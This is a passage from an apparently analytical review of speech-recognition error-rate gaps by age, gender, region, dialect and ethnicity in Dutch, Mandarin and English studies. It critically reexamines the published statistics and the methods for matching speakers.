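Two more recent systems show the same shift. In *Uncovering Bias in ASR Systems*, Fuckner, Horsman and colleagues (2023) ran Jasmin-CGN through wav2vec2, a Meta system that learns mostly from untranscribed audio, and the large-v2 version of Whisper. Their averages combine native speakers from the Netherlands and Flanders. Whisper had a WER of 13.9% for children and 8.7% for older adults in reading, but 16.9% and 19.6% in speech to a machine. Both systems had a higher WER for boys than for girls in reading, and a higher WER for girls than for boys in speech to a machine. For Whisper, the differences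 were 3.2 and 2.7 points. A comparison of boys and girls therefore needs to specify the speech format, even when it covers only native speakers.

The native/non-native gap is more complicated. In the following table of average WERs, the first three rows cover speakers in the Netherlands, while the last two, from Fuckner and colleagues, also include speakers in Flanders:

| Recogniser | Reading: native | Reading: non-native | Gap | To a machine: native | To a machine: non-native | Gap |
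|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 hybrid | 26.1 | 55.9 | 29.8 | 39.8 | 61.4 | 21.6 |
| 2023 hybrid | 19.6 | 42.7 | 23.1 | 29.4 | 43.3 | 13.9 |
| 2023 end-to-end | 21.6 | 46.1 | 24.5 | 29.4 | 46.1 | 16.7 |
| wav2vec2 | 13.2 | 28.1 | 14.9 | 22.4 | 39.0 | 16.6 |
| Whisper | 10.2 | 18.9 | 8.7 | 16.6 | 28.0 | 11.4 |

In the first three rows, the gap is roughly eight or nine points smaller when people talk to a machine than when they read aloud. Non-native speakers' WER stayed level or rose, and the gap narrowed only because native speakers' WER rose more.

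Feng and colleagues attributed the narrowing to native speakers articulating more carefully when they read, while non-native speakers sound much the same in both formats. The last two rows are hard to reconcile with this explanation. With Whisper, non-native speakers' WER was nine points higher in the machine dialogues than in reading, and with wav2vec2 it was eleven points higher. The gap between native and non-native speakers also widened. Perhaps the older recognisers did so badly on non-native speech that a harder format could hardly raise their error rates, though the addition of speakers in Flanders may also play a part. The ratio of non-native to native WER, however, falls from reading to machine dialogue in every row, from 1.85 to 1.69 for Whisper.

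Differences in the reference transcripts may exaggerate the gap. One member of the team had the impression that transcribers corrected children's mistakes but wrote down those of non-native adults word for word, including restarts. If so, a recogniser that outputs the intended word would be marked correct for a child but wrong for a non-native adult.

Another Dutch test suggests that the gender gap depends on speech format among adults too. Raes, Lensink and Pechenizkiy (2024), in *Everyone deserves their voice to be heard*, ran five sizes of Whisper on almost 37 hours of Dutch public television and radio. The medium model, the most accurate of the five, had an overall WER of 22.3% for women and 28.2% for men. In political and news programmes, its WER was also lower for women, at 15.7% against 19.9%. In comedy, children's programmes and informal talk shows, it was higher for women, at 36.0%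 against 31.2%, and the other four models also had a higher WER for women in these shows. But none of the differences in the informal shows was significant, and the researchers had no record of speakers' ages or accents, so a different mix of ages or accents among the women and men in those shows could account for the reversal.

### Region within the Netherlands and across the border

The third claim in the summary by Herron and colleagues is that regional gaps are largest among children and teenagers and smallest among older adults. Whether that is true depends on what counts as a region. The hybrid recogniser's results, in percentage points, point in opposite directions:

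| | Flanders minus Netherlands, reading | Flanders minus Netherlands, to a machine | Widest gap within the Netherlands, reading | Widest gap within the Netherlands, to a machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 9.5 | 17.5 | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| Teenagers | 16.1 | 12.7 | 2.0 | 4.1 |
| Older adults | 3.9 | 5.8 | 11.7 | 13.1 |

The gap between the two countries is smallest among older adults, but the gap within the Netherlands is by far the largest among them. The end-to-end recogniser shows the same pattern within the Netherlands in both formats. Treating Flanders as a fifth region, as Feng and colleagues did, mixes the two patterns. With the hybrid recogniser, the gap in reading between the best and worst of the five regions is then 11.5 points for children, 16.4 for teenagers and 11.7 for older adults. Even on that definition, the claim that the gap is smallest among older adults narrowly fails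 for reading, though it holds for speech to a machine.

The teenagers' 2.0-point gap is unreliable because the region with the worst result, the transitional one, has only four speakers. Without those speakers, the widest gap in reading falls to 0.3 points.

Both patterns have plausible explanations. Feng and colleagues took the Dutch pattern as a sign that older people have stronger regional accents than the young. Herygers, Verkhodanova and colleagues (2023), in *BIAS in Flemish automatic speech recognition*, attribute the gap between countries to the Dutch of Belgium and that of the Netherlands diverging, so that older Flemish speakers sound closer to their Dutch peers than Flemish children do to theirs. This would also explain why age affects recognition differently in the two countries. With the 2021 recogniser, they found that the best-recognised native group was older adults in Flanders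 and teenagers in the Netherlands. Flemish children's WER on read speech was about 65% higher than that of older Flemish adults.

Herygers and colleagues also divided Flanders into four regions. For read speech, WER was 22.4% higher in relative terms for speakers from West Flanders than for speakers from Brabant, in the centre, and 20.9% higher for speakers from Limburg, in the east. The "Flanders" figures in the earlier tables therefore average over quite different varieties, and the same may well be true of the figures for "the south".

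The difference between the two regional gaps is clearer with newer recognisers. In the reading tests by Fuckner and colleagues, Whisper's WER for Flemish speakers was less than two points above its average for the Dutch regions at every age. The large Flemish gap in earlier studies therefore seems to come from training on speech from only one country. But southern Dutch older adults still had the highest WER of any older group with both systems and in both formats. In reading, Whisper's WER was 12.0% for them and 5.9% for older northerners, compared with 25.0% and 13.3% for the 2023 hybrid. The gap roughly halved in percentage points, but the ratio rose slightly, from 1.9 to 2.0. These groups were small, with 16 and 17 people.

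Fuckner and colleagues did not cross region with gender, so their results can't show how southern girls fared. Southern children as a whole had an unremarkable WER in reading with Whisper, at 13.5%, and the lowest WER of any region in speech to a machine. Their average with the hybrid was similarly unremarkable, even though girls and boys differed by ten points.

Whisper occasionally fell into a loop and repeated nonsense, which pushed some WERs to almost 100%. The researchers could find no pattern in when this happened. In a group as small as nine speakers, one person with a WER of 100% instead of 12% would raise the per-speaker average by nearly ten points, as much as the southern gap.

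### Which sounds go wrong

Feng and colleagues looked for causes by computing error rates for phonemes, the speech sounds that distinguish words. If a group pronounces certain sounds differently, the recognizer's errors on that group's speech should be concentrated in those sounds.

The worst-recognised sounds were mostly the same across groups. In the 2023 study by Feng and colleagues, women and men shared four of the five worst-recognised sounds, so the men's disadvantage doesn't come from a few male pronunciations. Age groups differed a little more. For Flemish speakers, the vowels in *huis* (house) and *koud* (cold) were among the worst with both recognisers, which fits a difference in accent. The 2021 results also hinted at an accent effect in the south of the Netherlands, where errors were frequent on the consonant at the start of *goed* (good), which southerners pronounce more softly.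 The researchers concluded that pronunciation explains only a fraction of the gaps, and suggested that pitch, speaking rate, intonation and choice of words might also contribute.

The method is fairly crude, because it uses a pronunciation dictionary to convert both the reference transcript and the recogniser's output into sounds. It therefore measures which sounds occur in misrecognised words, not how speakers pronounced them. Herygers and colleagues repeated the analysis for Flemish with different software and found a different list of problem sounds, which was nearly the same for every group. Both teams analysed one attribute at a time, so neither analysis covers combined groups such as southern girls.

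Patel and Scharenborg (2023), in *Using Data Augmentations and VTLN to Reduce Bias*, tested the effect of vocal tract length by rescaling the frequencies in each recording to compensate for it. With a rescaling model fitted to speech from Jasmin-CGN, Dutch children's reading WER fell from 42.9% to 37.5%, while teenagers' rose slightly, from 22.1% to 23.0%. The gap between them shrank from 20.8 points to 14.5. Vocal tract length seems to account for some of the children's disadvantage in reading, but well under half of it.

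### The same design in Mandarin

Feng and colleagues also tested Mandarin, using recordings of 78 adults from seven regions of China reading aloud. They counted wrong characters instead of wrong words. The hybrid recogniser had an error rate of 3.1% for women and 3.5% for men, a 0.4-point gap that was not significant (p = 0.419). In most regions, the gap was close to zero. In the Min region, on the south-east coast, the error rate was 3.8% for women and 6.4% for men, a 2.6-point gap (p = 0.054). The end-to-end recogniser had a gap of 2.2 points there (p = 0.104).

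The researchers concluded that there was no gender bias, but with five women and five men from the Min region, "no evidence either way" would be more accurate. Men there had on average 1.7 times the error rate of women, which would matter if the difference were real. But if no region had a gender gap and the seven regional tests were independent, at least one p-value of 0.054 or lower would turn up about a third of the time.

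### Newer recognisers and the same recordings

Better recognisers have greatly lowered Dutch error rates, but the exact reduction is hard to determine. Zhang, De Valck and Scharenborg (2026), in *Speech recognition performance disparities between Dutch diverse speaker groups*, found that results depended significantly on how researchers process the data and on the settings a recogniser uses to produce its output. Comparing groups within one study is therefore much safer than comparing a group's score across studies.

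Extra training can lower a group's error rate in one speech format and raise it in another. Patel and colleagues trained a small version of Whisper further on the standard adult speech that Feng and colleagues had used. For non-native adults, the WER fell from 73.1% to 58.3% in speech to a machine but rose from 58.1% to 60.8% in reading. The average WER for reading across all five speaker groups still fell slightly, from 42.9% to 42.3%, mainly because recognition improved for native teenagers and older adults, so the average alone doesn't show the worse result for non-native adults.

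In the broadest recent test, Zhang and colleagues compared nine systems from Google, Microsoft, Meta, NVIDIA and OpenAI with three models of their own. Overall accuracy varied widely, but largely the same groups fared worse across systems. For most systems, proficiency in Dutch and severe motor speech impairments made more difference than demographic or sociolinguistic attributes. Company updates did not always improve recognition for these groups or narrow the gaps between them.

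Zhang and colleagues infer that current training data represent demographic variation well. The Whisper results support this inference for Flemish speech. It needs more care for attributes such as gender, because the hybrid recogniser also showed a small average effect for Dutch children even though there was a ten-point gap among the southern children.

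## Race, dialect and gender in English

Intersectional audits of English speech recognition mostly combine gender with dialect or race, and their results differ on whether recognisers do worse with women or men. An early audit, *Gender and Dialect Bias in YouTube's Automatic Captions* (Tatman, 2017), found a disadvantage for women. It checked YouTube's captions for 80 native speakers, eight men and eight women from each of five regions: California, Georgia, New England, New Zealand and Scotland. All had posted an "accent tag" video, in which people say where they come from and read out words whose pronunciation varies, such as "caramel" and "lawyer".

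The captions had a higher WER for women than for men, and of the five regions, Scotland had the highest WER. The gender gap also differed significantly between regions and was widest in New Zealand and New England. Women did not reliably have a lower WER than men in any region.

A list of single words is an unusually hard test, because a recogniser can't use neighbouring words to guess an unclear one. There was also only one recording per person, so the effect of a poor microphone can't be separated from that of a poorly recognised voice. Pitch could explain a gap between women and men, so Tatman shifted one woman's recording up and down by as much as 60 Hz and had YouTube caption all seven versions. Pitch made no significant difference, but YouTube made only nine errors in 434 words, so a difference would have been hard to detect. Tatman had no information on the speakers' race and chose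 not to guess it.

A follow-up the same year, *Effects of Talker Dialect, Gender & Race on Accuracy of Bing Speech* (Tatman and Kasten, 2017), compared YouTube's captions with Microsoft's Bing Speech on four dialects of American English. Neither system's WER differed reliably between women and men, so the earlier gender gap did not reappear. YouTube's WER did differ by dialect and race, and was lowest for white speakers and for General American, the accent usually treated as standard. Bing's differences by dialect and race were not statistically reliable.

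### Five commercial systems and the choice of scale

The best-known audit of race in speech recognition, *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), found a disadvantage for men. Koenecke, Nam and colleagues tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers. The Black speakers came from the Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL), a public collection of interviews, and the white speakers from a similar collection made in California. The researchers chose 2,141 clips from each group, with similar mixes of age, gender and clip length. They submitted the paper in October 2019, so the products tested are now at least seven years old.

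Averaged over the five systems, the WER was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Every system had a gap, from 27% against 15% for Microsoft to 45% against 23% for Apple. Crossing race with gender gives the first four figures in this table, and the rest follow from them by arithmetic:

| | Black speakers | White speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Men's WER | 41% | 21% |
| Women's WER | 30% | 17% |
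| Gender gap in points | 11 | 4 |
| Men's WER divided by women's | 1.37 | 1.24 |
| Words per error, men | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| Words per error, women | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| Gender gap in words per error | 0.9 | 1.1 |

Black men had the highest WER, whereas in *Gender Shades* it was darker-skinned women who fared worst.

The size of the interaction depends on the scale. In percentage points, the gender gap among Black speakers is nearly three times the gap among white speakers. As a ratio, it is only slightly larger. In average words per error, it is slightly smaller, though rounding in the published figures could affect this last comparison.

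The WER of Black men can also be predicted from the WERs of the other three groups. If the disadvantages of being Black and of being male added up in percentage points, Black men would have a WER of 34%. If they multiplied, it would be 37%. If they added up in words per error, it would be 45%. The actual figure is 41%, which is worse than expected on the first two scales and better than expected on the third.

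Percentage points seem the most useful scale here, since they correspond to the extra corrections a person must make per hundred words. But for someone who needs a transcript to be usable at all, the average may matter less than the share of very bad results. Koenecke and colleagues found that 23% of clips from Black speakers had a WER above 50%, compared with 1.6% of clips from white speakers. That share was about fourteen times as high for Black speakers, although their average WER was less than twice as high.

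The matching made Black and white speakers comparable, but not women and men of the same race. Koenecke and colleagues checked for this with regressions that adjusted for age and clip length, and the gender gap remained substantially larger among Black speakers. The size of the interaction between race and gender is less certain than the published standard errors of about half a point suggest. Treating each clip as independent would give standard errors that small, but the 2,141 clips of Black speakers came from only 73 people.

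Speech recognition performed worse for men in Koenecke and colleagues' study, but worse for women in Tatman's. Koenecke and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that men speak more informally in conversation, with shortened pronunciations and more hesitations. People reading out a word list, as in Tatman's study, have little opportunity to do either. The difference in speech format could therefore explain the conflicting results, although the two studies also used different systems and speakers.

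### Cities and dialect density

The averages for Black speakers combine three places with very different results:

| Interview site | Speakers | Race | Median WER | Dialect density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Princeville, North Carolina | 21 | Black | 38% | 0.19 |
| Washington, DC | 39 | Black | 31% | 0.088 |
| Rochester, New York | 13 | Black | 20% | 0.047 |
| Sacramento, California | 17 | White | 18% | not measured |
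| Humboldt County, California | 25 | White | 15% | not measured |

The Black speakers in Rochester had almost the same median WER as the white speakers in Sacramento. A likely reason is dialect density (last column), which is the number of features of African American English in a clip divided by the number of words. A linguist counted features of pronunciation and grammar in 50 clips from each of the three sites. One 13-word clip from Princeville had five features, including "done" in "it done changed", which gives a density of 0.38. Sites and clips with more features also had more errors.

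Recording conditions could explain part of this pattern. The Princeville interviews were recorded on cassette tape in 2004, while those in the other two places were recorded digitally in 2016. The Rochester sample, with 13 speakers, may also be unrepresentative, and Koenecke and colleagues say they can't tell whether the differences between sites would hold more generally.

All the Black speakers in this study lived in the eastern United States and all the white speakers in California, so race and region overlap completely. Region alone is an unlikely explanation, however, given the link with dialect density and the results for 206 short phrases, such as "and then a lot of the", that Black and white speakers of the same gender and similar age had both happened to say. The average WER across the five systems on these phrases was 19.4% for Black speakers and 9.6% for white speakers. Because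 the words were identical, the difference must come from how people said them or from the recordings.

Dialect density might also explain why Black men fared worse than Black women. It averaged 0.13 in men's clips and 0.096 in women's, but this is weak evidence because the difference is only about one and a half times its standard error. The lists of dialect features may also fit men better. *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* (Cunningham, Adjagbodjou and colleagues, 2025), a review of 44 papers, notes that early research on the dialect concentrated on urban, working-class Black men, while later work found plenty of variation by gender, place and age. A list that drew on the early research could miss features that are more common among women.

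Site may also be a confounder, because the regressions adjusted for race, age, gender and clip length but not for where people lived. But it could hardly explain the whole 11-point gap. The two sites' medians differ by 18 points, so the share of men who came from Princeville would have to be about 60 percentage points higher than the share of women who did, and the share from Rochester lower by the same amount.

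### A gender gap that reverses between dialects

*Modeling Gender and Dialect Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition* (Harris, Mgbahurike and colleagues, 2024) found gender gaps in opposite directions, whereas both of Koenecke's run in the same direction. The researchers collected 13 hours of podcasts in four varieties: Standard American English, African American English, Chicano English (which originated among Mexican Americans) and Spanglish, which mixes English and Spanish. People with experience of the three minority varieties transcribed the recordings. The researchers tested eight models without further training: five versions of Whisper, two of wav2vec2, and HuBERT, which, like wav2vec2, learns mainly from untranscribed audio.

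| WER | Whisper medium: all | Men | Women | HuBERT: all | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | 20.5% | 17.9% | 20.0% | 29.7% | 22.5% | 32.3% |
| African American English | 22.4% | 35.3% | 16.6% | 39.6% | 57.5% | 31.8% |
| Chicano English | 38.2% | 44.7% | 27.5% | 35.0% | 46.6% | 15.9% |
| Spanglish | 42.2% | 58.0% | 26.0% | 46.1% | 59.7% | 32.1% |

Whisper medium, the most accurate model overall, had similar WERs for African American English and Standard American English, and the 1.9-point difference was not significant (p = 0.563). But men who spoke African American English had about twice the WER of men who spoke the standard variety, while women who spoke it had a slightly lower WER than women who spoke the standard variety. Men's WER was 18.7 points higher than women's in African American English but 2.1 points lower in Standard American English, an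 interaction of 20.8 points.

All eight models had a lower WER for men in Standard American English and a lower WER for women in each of the three minority varieties. Unlike the interaction in Koenecke's data, this one can't disappear with a change of scale, because any scale that keeps the groups in the same order will still put men ahead in Standard American English and women ahead in the minority varieties.

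The two dialect averages are close partly because of who was in the sample. If men and women had counted equally, Whisper medium's WER would have been 26.0% for African American English and 19.0% for Standard American English, a gap of seven points instead of two. The averages also seem to include recordings that the gender comparisons leave out, since the 20.5% average for Standard American English is higher than the figure for either men or women. This is probably because Harris and colleagues excluded podcasts with both male and female speakers from those comparisons. The difference is much larger for the smallest English-only Whisper model, whose WER in African American English was 38.0% for men, 20.7% for women and 81.6% overall.

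### How well the reversal holds up

Some of these numbers are based on very little speech. The collection has 52 speakers of Standard American English, 10 of African American English and 9 each of Chicano English and Spanglish. Splitting each dialect group by gender may leave only a few people in a subgroup, and one speaker with a bad microphone could shift its average by many points.

The groups in Harris and colleagues' study were small. The paper reports a t statistic and a p-value for each comparison, which together put an upper limit on the number of observations in the smaller group. For African American English, that limit is about 16 scored clips from men and about 25 from women. The tests also treat clips from the same podcast as independent, so the very small p-values for some comparisons are much weaker evidence than they appear.

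Code-switching, or moving between languages or dialects, is a more serious problem. Annotators marked it in 87% of the samples from women who spoke African American English and in none of those from men. In Chicano English and Spanglish, they marked it in all of the women's podcasts and none of the men's. If the women often switched into Standard American English, that alone would have made their speech easier to recognise. In the two Spanish-influenced varieties, nobody can separate the effect of gender from that of code-switching with these data. The labels are also puzzling, because Spanglish by definition mixes two languages, yet annotators marked no code-switching by the men who spoke it.

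Harris and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance but respond that women who spoke African American English without code-switching still had a much lower WER than the men. That comparison helps, though it relies on the remaining 13% of an already small group.

A weaker objection is that Whisper sometimes gets stuck repeating the same words. The smallest English-only version once wrote "Yeah, yeah" more than 30 times. Each repetition counts as an insertion, which pushed that model's WER to 112.7% for men speaking Chicano English and 170.9% for men speaking Spanglish. The researchers checked 100 samples per model and found repeated text in 12 from each of the two smallest Whisper versions, but in none from Whisper medium, HuBERT or wav2vec2. These other models show the same reversal, so repeated text can't be the main cause, but it makes the figures for the smallest Whisper models close to useless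 for measuring the size of the gap.

The models also made more errors for men than for women who speak African American English in a larger and more balanced sample, but the gap was much smaller. Harris and colleagues ran the same eight models on 800 samples from CORAAL, 404 from men and 396 from women, and all eight had a higher WER for men. Whisper medium's WER was 20.3% for men and 15.2% for women, a gap of 5 points, compared with 19 points in the podcasts. HuBERT's gap was about 10 points, compared with 26.

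CORAAL has no speakers of Standard American English, so it can't be used to confirm the other half of the reversal, that recognisers do better with men in that variety. The researchers' second check, on speeches in the European Parliament, found no significant difference between women and men, and the white men in Koenecke's interviews had a slightly higher WER than the white women. That claim therefore rests mainly on the podcasts. It seems safer to conclude that men are at a disadvantage in African American English, and that the gap is smaller, absent or reversed among speakers of the standard variety.

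The finding is easy to misremember because it is unexpected. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026), a paper on how users experience recognition errors, cites Harris and colleagues as finding the worst performance for women who speak minority dialects. The tables in Harris and colleagues' paper show the opposite for all eight models.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

More recent tests tend to report results by race and gender separately, or to cover speakers of only one race, so they provide limited evidence about groups defined by both.

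Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, tested commercial systems from Amazon, Apple, Google and IBM on speakers from four ethnic groups in Washington State. Everyone came from the same region and read the same words in the sentence "write ___ today", so the study avoids the overlap between race and region in Koenecke's comparison. The tests date from 2022, so the systems are not new.

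| WER | African American | White | Chicano | Yakama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 9% | 7% | 13% | 12% |
| Apple | 24% | 14% | 24% | 24% |
| Google | 26% | 16% | 21% | 23% |
| IBM | 21% | 21% | 35% | 23% |
| Average | 20% | 15% | 23% | 21% |

The Yakama are a Native American people of the region. White speakers had the lowest word error rate with every system except IBM's, where they tied with African American speakers. Each ethnic group consisted of two men and two women, so dividing the groups by gender would have left two people in each. Scott and colleagues reasonably say that 16 speakers are too few to study combinations of ethnicity, gender and age.

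The paper attributes much of the gap to particular features of pronunciation, especially of vowels, such as keeping "cot" and "caught" distinct, but the evidence for this is thin. Google's system made 735 more errors on the African American speakers than on the white speakers. The three features for which the paper lists counts coincided with 11 errors for the African American speakers and 7 for the white speakers, so they can account for only about four of the 735.

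*Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) is the largest recent test of gender differences within African American English. It tested five open models, including the smallest English-only Whisper, on 10,036 utterances from 223 people in CORAAL, 113 men and 110 women. Men had a higher WER in every analysis and with every model, by about 2 to 7 points, though the difference was not always significant. The study had no white comparison group, so it can't determine whether this gap is specific to African American English.

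Mojarad and Tang mainly studied how two features of the dialect affect errors, and included gender only as a control variable. One feature is leaving out "is" or "are", as in "She happy". The other is dropping the last consonant of a cluster, so that "test" sounds like "tes". In utterances with no consonant clusters of this kind, a missing verb was associated with a WER 10 to 14 points higher, while a dropped consonant raised an utterance's WER by about 3 points at most. When both occurred, their effects roughly added up, although the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a moderate interaction.

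Men use dialect more heavily, but these two features don't seem to explain their higher WER. In the utterances that could have both features, men's WER was still 4 to 7 points higher after adjustment for the two features and for age, and the difference was significant for all five models. Many other dialect features could explain the difference. The adjustment for dropped consonants is also crude, because the software that identified them agreed with one human coder on 64% of cases and with another on 41%. The two humans agreed with each other on only 60%.

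Old recordings are unlikely to explain the gender gap. About 51% of the men and 45% of the women in the study were recorded in the 1960s. Even if those recordings had a WER 30 points higher than the rest, this 6-point imbalance would produce a gender gap of less than 2 points.

This evidence is not fully independent. Koenecke's Black speakers, the 800 samples in Harris's first check and all of Mojarad and Tang's speakers come from CORAAL. A peculiarity of its interviews, such as men being more relaxed or sitting further from the microphone, would affect all three studies.

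*Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2026) did not find this gap in CORAAL when it tested models that output phonetic symbols instead of words. Their error rates were similar for women and men. Perhaps men's speech is no harder to convert into sounds, and the difficulty comes in turning the sounds into words. But errors in symbols and errors in words are different measures, and a small gap on one could easily fail to appear on the other.

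Newer systems have not necessarily closed the gaps. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. The gap between a standard accent and the accent with the highest WER narrowed significantly over time in only two of the eight sets. Some newer systems did far worse than older ones on a minority accent, in one case by 65 points. The recordings mostly feature people who speak English as a second language, and none of the collections is of African American English, so the results suggest that gaps for that dialect may also persist but don't measure them.

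Whether newer models have narrowed the gap between women and men again depends on if it is measured in absolute or relative terms. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) compares open models on Fair-Speech, a dataset that records speakers' gender and ethnicity. An older wav2vec2 model had a WER of 27.5% for women and 37.9% for men, while Whisper large-v3 had 6.8% and 9.0%. The gap fell from 10.4 percentage points to 2.2, but men's WER was still about a third higher than women's. With the larger of two Granite models from IBM, men's WER was 59% higher. On another dataset, Common Voice, Whisper large-v3 had a WER of 11.1% for both women and men.

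The Fair-Speech results for gender and ethnicity are in separate tables, so they can't show whether the gap between women and men differs across ethnic groups.

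## When crossing attributes makes a gap disappear

Crossing attributes can also show that a gap between groups has little to do with the attribute that defines them. In Fair-speech, men have a much higher WER than women, but far more of the men than of the women are Black, and recognisers make more errors with Black speakers. To find out whether gender itself matters, an auditor has to compare women and men who match on ethnicity, age and every other recorded attribute.

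### Statistical parity and its conditional version

Statistical parity means every group gets a given outcome at the same rate. Conditional statistical parity requires this only among people who match on certain other factors. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) illustrates both with algorithms that help courts decide whom to detain before trial. Statistical parity holds if the courts detain equal shares of Black and white defendants, and conditional statistical parity holds if those shares are equal among defendants with the same number of prior convictions.

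A system can fail statistical parity and still pass a test that controls for other attributes. In *Fairness Definitions Explained*, Verma and Rubin (2018) trained a classifier on the records of 1,000 German loan applicants and compared married or divorced men with married or divorced women. The chance of a good predicted credit score was 81% for the men and 75% for the women, so the classifier failed statistical parity. When they controlled for the amount requested, credit history, employment and age, the figures were 46% and 49%, which they considered close enough to pass the conditional test. Both rates fell so far that the second pair presumably describes one particular kind of applicant, which would make it weak evidence about the others.

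Herron and colleagues apply the same idea to error rates. A recogniser satisfies statistical parity if women and men have the same average WER, and conditional parity if they have the same average among otherwise similar speakers. Ideally the recordings would also match in background noise and word difficulty.

### Matching speakers step by step

For gender, the procedure of Herron and colleagues works as follows:

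1. Choose one value for each of the other attributes, for example Black, aged 31 to 45, on a low income and a native speaker of English.
2. Take the speakers who fit that description, and calculate the per-speaker average WER for the women, for the men and for everyone together.
3. Express the women's and the men's WER as percentages above or below the joint figure.
4. Repeat this for every other combination of values that includes both women and men.
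5. Average the percentages over all the combinations, and test whether the result differs from zero by more than chance would explain.

The last step gives every combination the same weight, regardless of its size. Suppose one combination has five women with a WER of 8% and five men with 12%, and another has 40 women with 11% and 40 men with 9%. Men's WER is 20% above the joint figure in the small combination and 10% below it in the large one, so the procedure puts men 5% above on average. Yet eight out of nine speakers belong to the combination in which men do better. Weighting by speakers would reverse the result, giving men a WER of 9.3% and women 10.7%.

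### Fair-speech before matching

Fair-speech is a public test set from Meta. Veliche, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition*, paid 593 people in the United States to record about 26,500 voice commands on mobile devices. The participants answered prompts in their own words, such as how they would search for a song or arrange to meet friends. They also reported their age, gender, ethnicity, income and first language. With the large-v2 version of Whisper, the results were:

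| Group | Speakers | WER |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 321 | 3.9% |
| Men | 272 | 7.9% |
| Black | 180 | 9.5% |
| White | 124 | 4.0% |
| Five other ethnic groups | 17 to 105 each | 3.7% to 5.1% |
| Aged 18–22 | 84 | 4.5% |
| Aged 23–30 | 95 | 4.6% |
| Aged 31–45 | 285 | 7.5% |
| Aged 46–65 | 129 | 3.7% |
| Native English speakers | 482 | 6.1% |
| Non-native speakers | 111 | 3.8% |

Men had twice the word error rate of women, and native speakers did worse than non-native speakers. Veliche and colleagues warned that the Black group had many more recordings from men than from women. Their regression allowed for differences between individual speakers but included only one demographic attribute at a time, so it couldn't separate the effect of gender from that of ethnicity. They explained the gender gap with a sociolinguistic theory that women tend to speak in a more standard way.

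Newer recognisers show similar gaps. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B was the most accurate of nine models on Fair-speech. Its WER was 3.1% for women and 6.8% for men, and 2.8% for white speakers and 8.5% for Black speakers.

### The same recordings after matching

Herron and colleagues reanalysed Fair-speech with three open models (the medium version of Whisper and two versions of wav2vec2). They removed speakers and recordings whose WER was more than three standard deviations from the mean, along with recordings that had a signal-to-noise ratio below 10 decibels (speech less than ten times as powerful as the background noise). They also merged the rarer first languages into one category.

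Without matching, they found the same pattern as Veliche and colleagues, and several parts of it made them suspicious. Voices change little in middle age, so there was no obvious reason for people aged 31 to 45 to do worse than people aged 46 to 65. The gap between men and women was also far larger than in comparable studies.

With matching, ethnicity was the only attribute that had a significant effect on average; age and gender did not. Recognition was worse for Black speakers than for otherwise similar speakers, and better for white speakers. Herron and colleagues conclude that the disadvantage for Black speakers holds across every combination of the other attributes. Their significance test covers only the average over combinations, so it supports the slightly weaker claim that Black speakers are at a disadvantage on average.

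Women had a much higher WER than men in some combinations and a much lower one in others. Herron and colleagues write that they can "reasonably rule out" a broad effect of gender, which is fair if "broad" means an effect in a consistent direction. But the recogniser's accuracy may still differ greatly between women and men within particular groups, or the scatter may come from having a handful of speakers in each combination. The caption of their chart also describes each data point as a statistically significant difference, so the average may leave out combinations without a significant gap and describe only those with large ones.

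The ethnic imbalance can't explain the original gender gap by itself. Black speakers made 7,807 of the recordings and men made 12,049. Even if every recording by a Black speaker had come from a man, Black speakers would account for 65% of the men's recordings and none of the women's. With Whisper large-v2, Black speakers' WER was 5.5 points above everyone else's, so this imbalance would produce a gender gap of about 3.6 points (0.65 × 5.5), less than the actual gap of 4 points, and the real imbalance was smaller. Some of the gap must therefore have disappeared for other reasons, such as imbalances in age or income, the removal of outliers, the switch to per-speaker averages, or gaps in opposite directions cancelling out.

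Ethnicity is a simpler explanation for the disadvantage of native English speakers. For almost every first language except English, nearly all the speakers in Fair-speech belong to one ethnic group, so Herron and colleagues split only the native English speakers by ethnicity. Black native speakers had the highest WER of any group with all three models. White speakers had the lowest WER of the native groups, though the difference was not always significant. Otherwise, native and non-native speakers did not differ consistently.

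The published averages for Whisper large-v2 fit this account. If all the Black speakers were native speakers of English, the other native speakers had a WER of about 4.2%, compared with 3.8% for non-native speakers, so excluding Black speakers removes most of the gap between native and non-native speakers. For this comparison, Herron and colleagues stopped matching on gender, age and income because their earlier results suggested that these had no broad effect. This is a weakness because men are overrepresented among the Black speakers, so any real disadvantage for men would inflate the Black native speakers' WER.

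Non-native speakers in Fair-speech may also sound much like native ones. Cheng, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Linguistic Distance Segregates Latent Representations in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, tested four models on six collections of English speech. Speakers whose first language was more distant from English generally had higher error rates, but in Fair-speech they had lower ones. Cheng and colleagues asked four listeners to tell native from non-native speakers in Fair-speech. The listeners were right 58.8% of the time on average, and only two did significantly better than guessing. The speakers were all recruited in the United States, so their accents may have moved towards American English.

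### Odds ratios in the Sonos dataset

Another way to hold attributes fixed is to put several of them into one regression. *Sonos Voice Control Bias Assessment Dataset* (Sekkat, Leroy and colleagues, 2024) does this with about 170,000 music commands that 1,038 people in the United States read from scripts. Two genders, five age ranges and eight groups by region or origin make 80 crossed groups. Six of the eight are groups of native English speakers from different regions. The other two, labeled LatinX and Asian, are native speakers of Spanish from Latin America and native speakers of Asian languages.

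Sekkat and colleagues measured how often the system understood a command exactly, meaning that it identified the requested action and every detail, such as the artist and song. By this measure, one wrong word in a song title can make the system misunderstand a command. They argue that this is closer to a user's experience than WER. Their test system transcribed speech with a version of wav2vec2 that they had trained further on part of the dataset, and a second model interpreted the transcripts. The system's WER was only 2.5%, but it misunderstood 11% of the commands.

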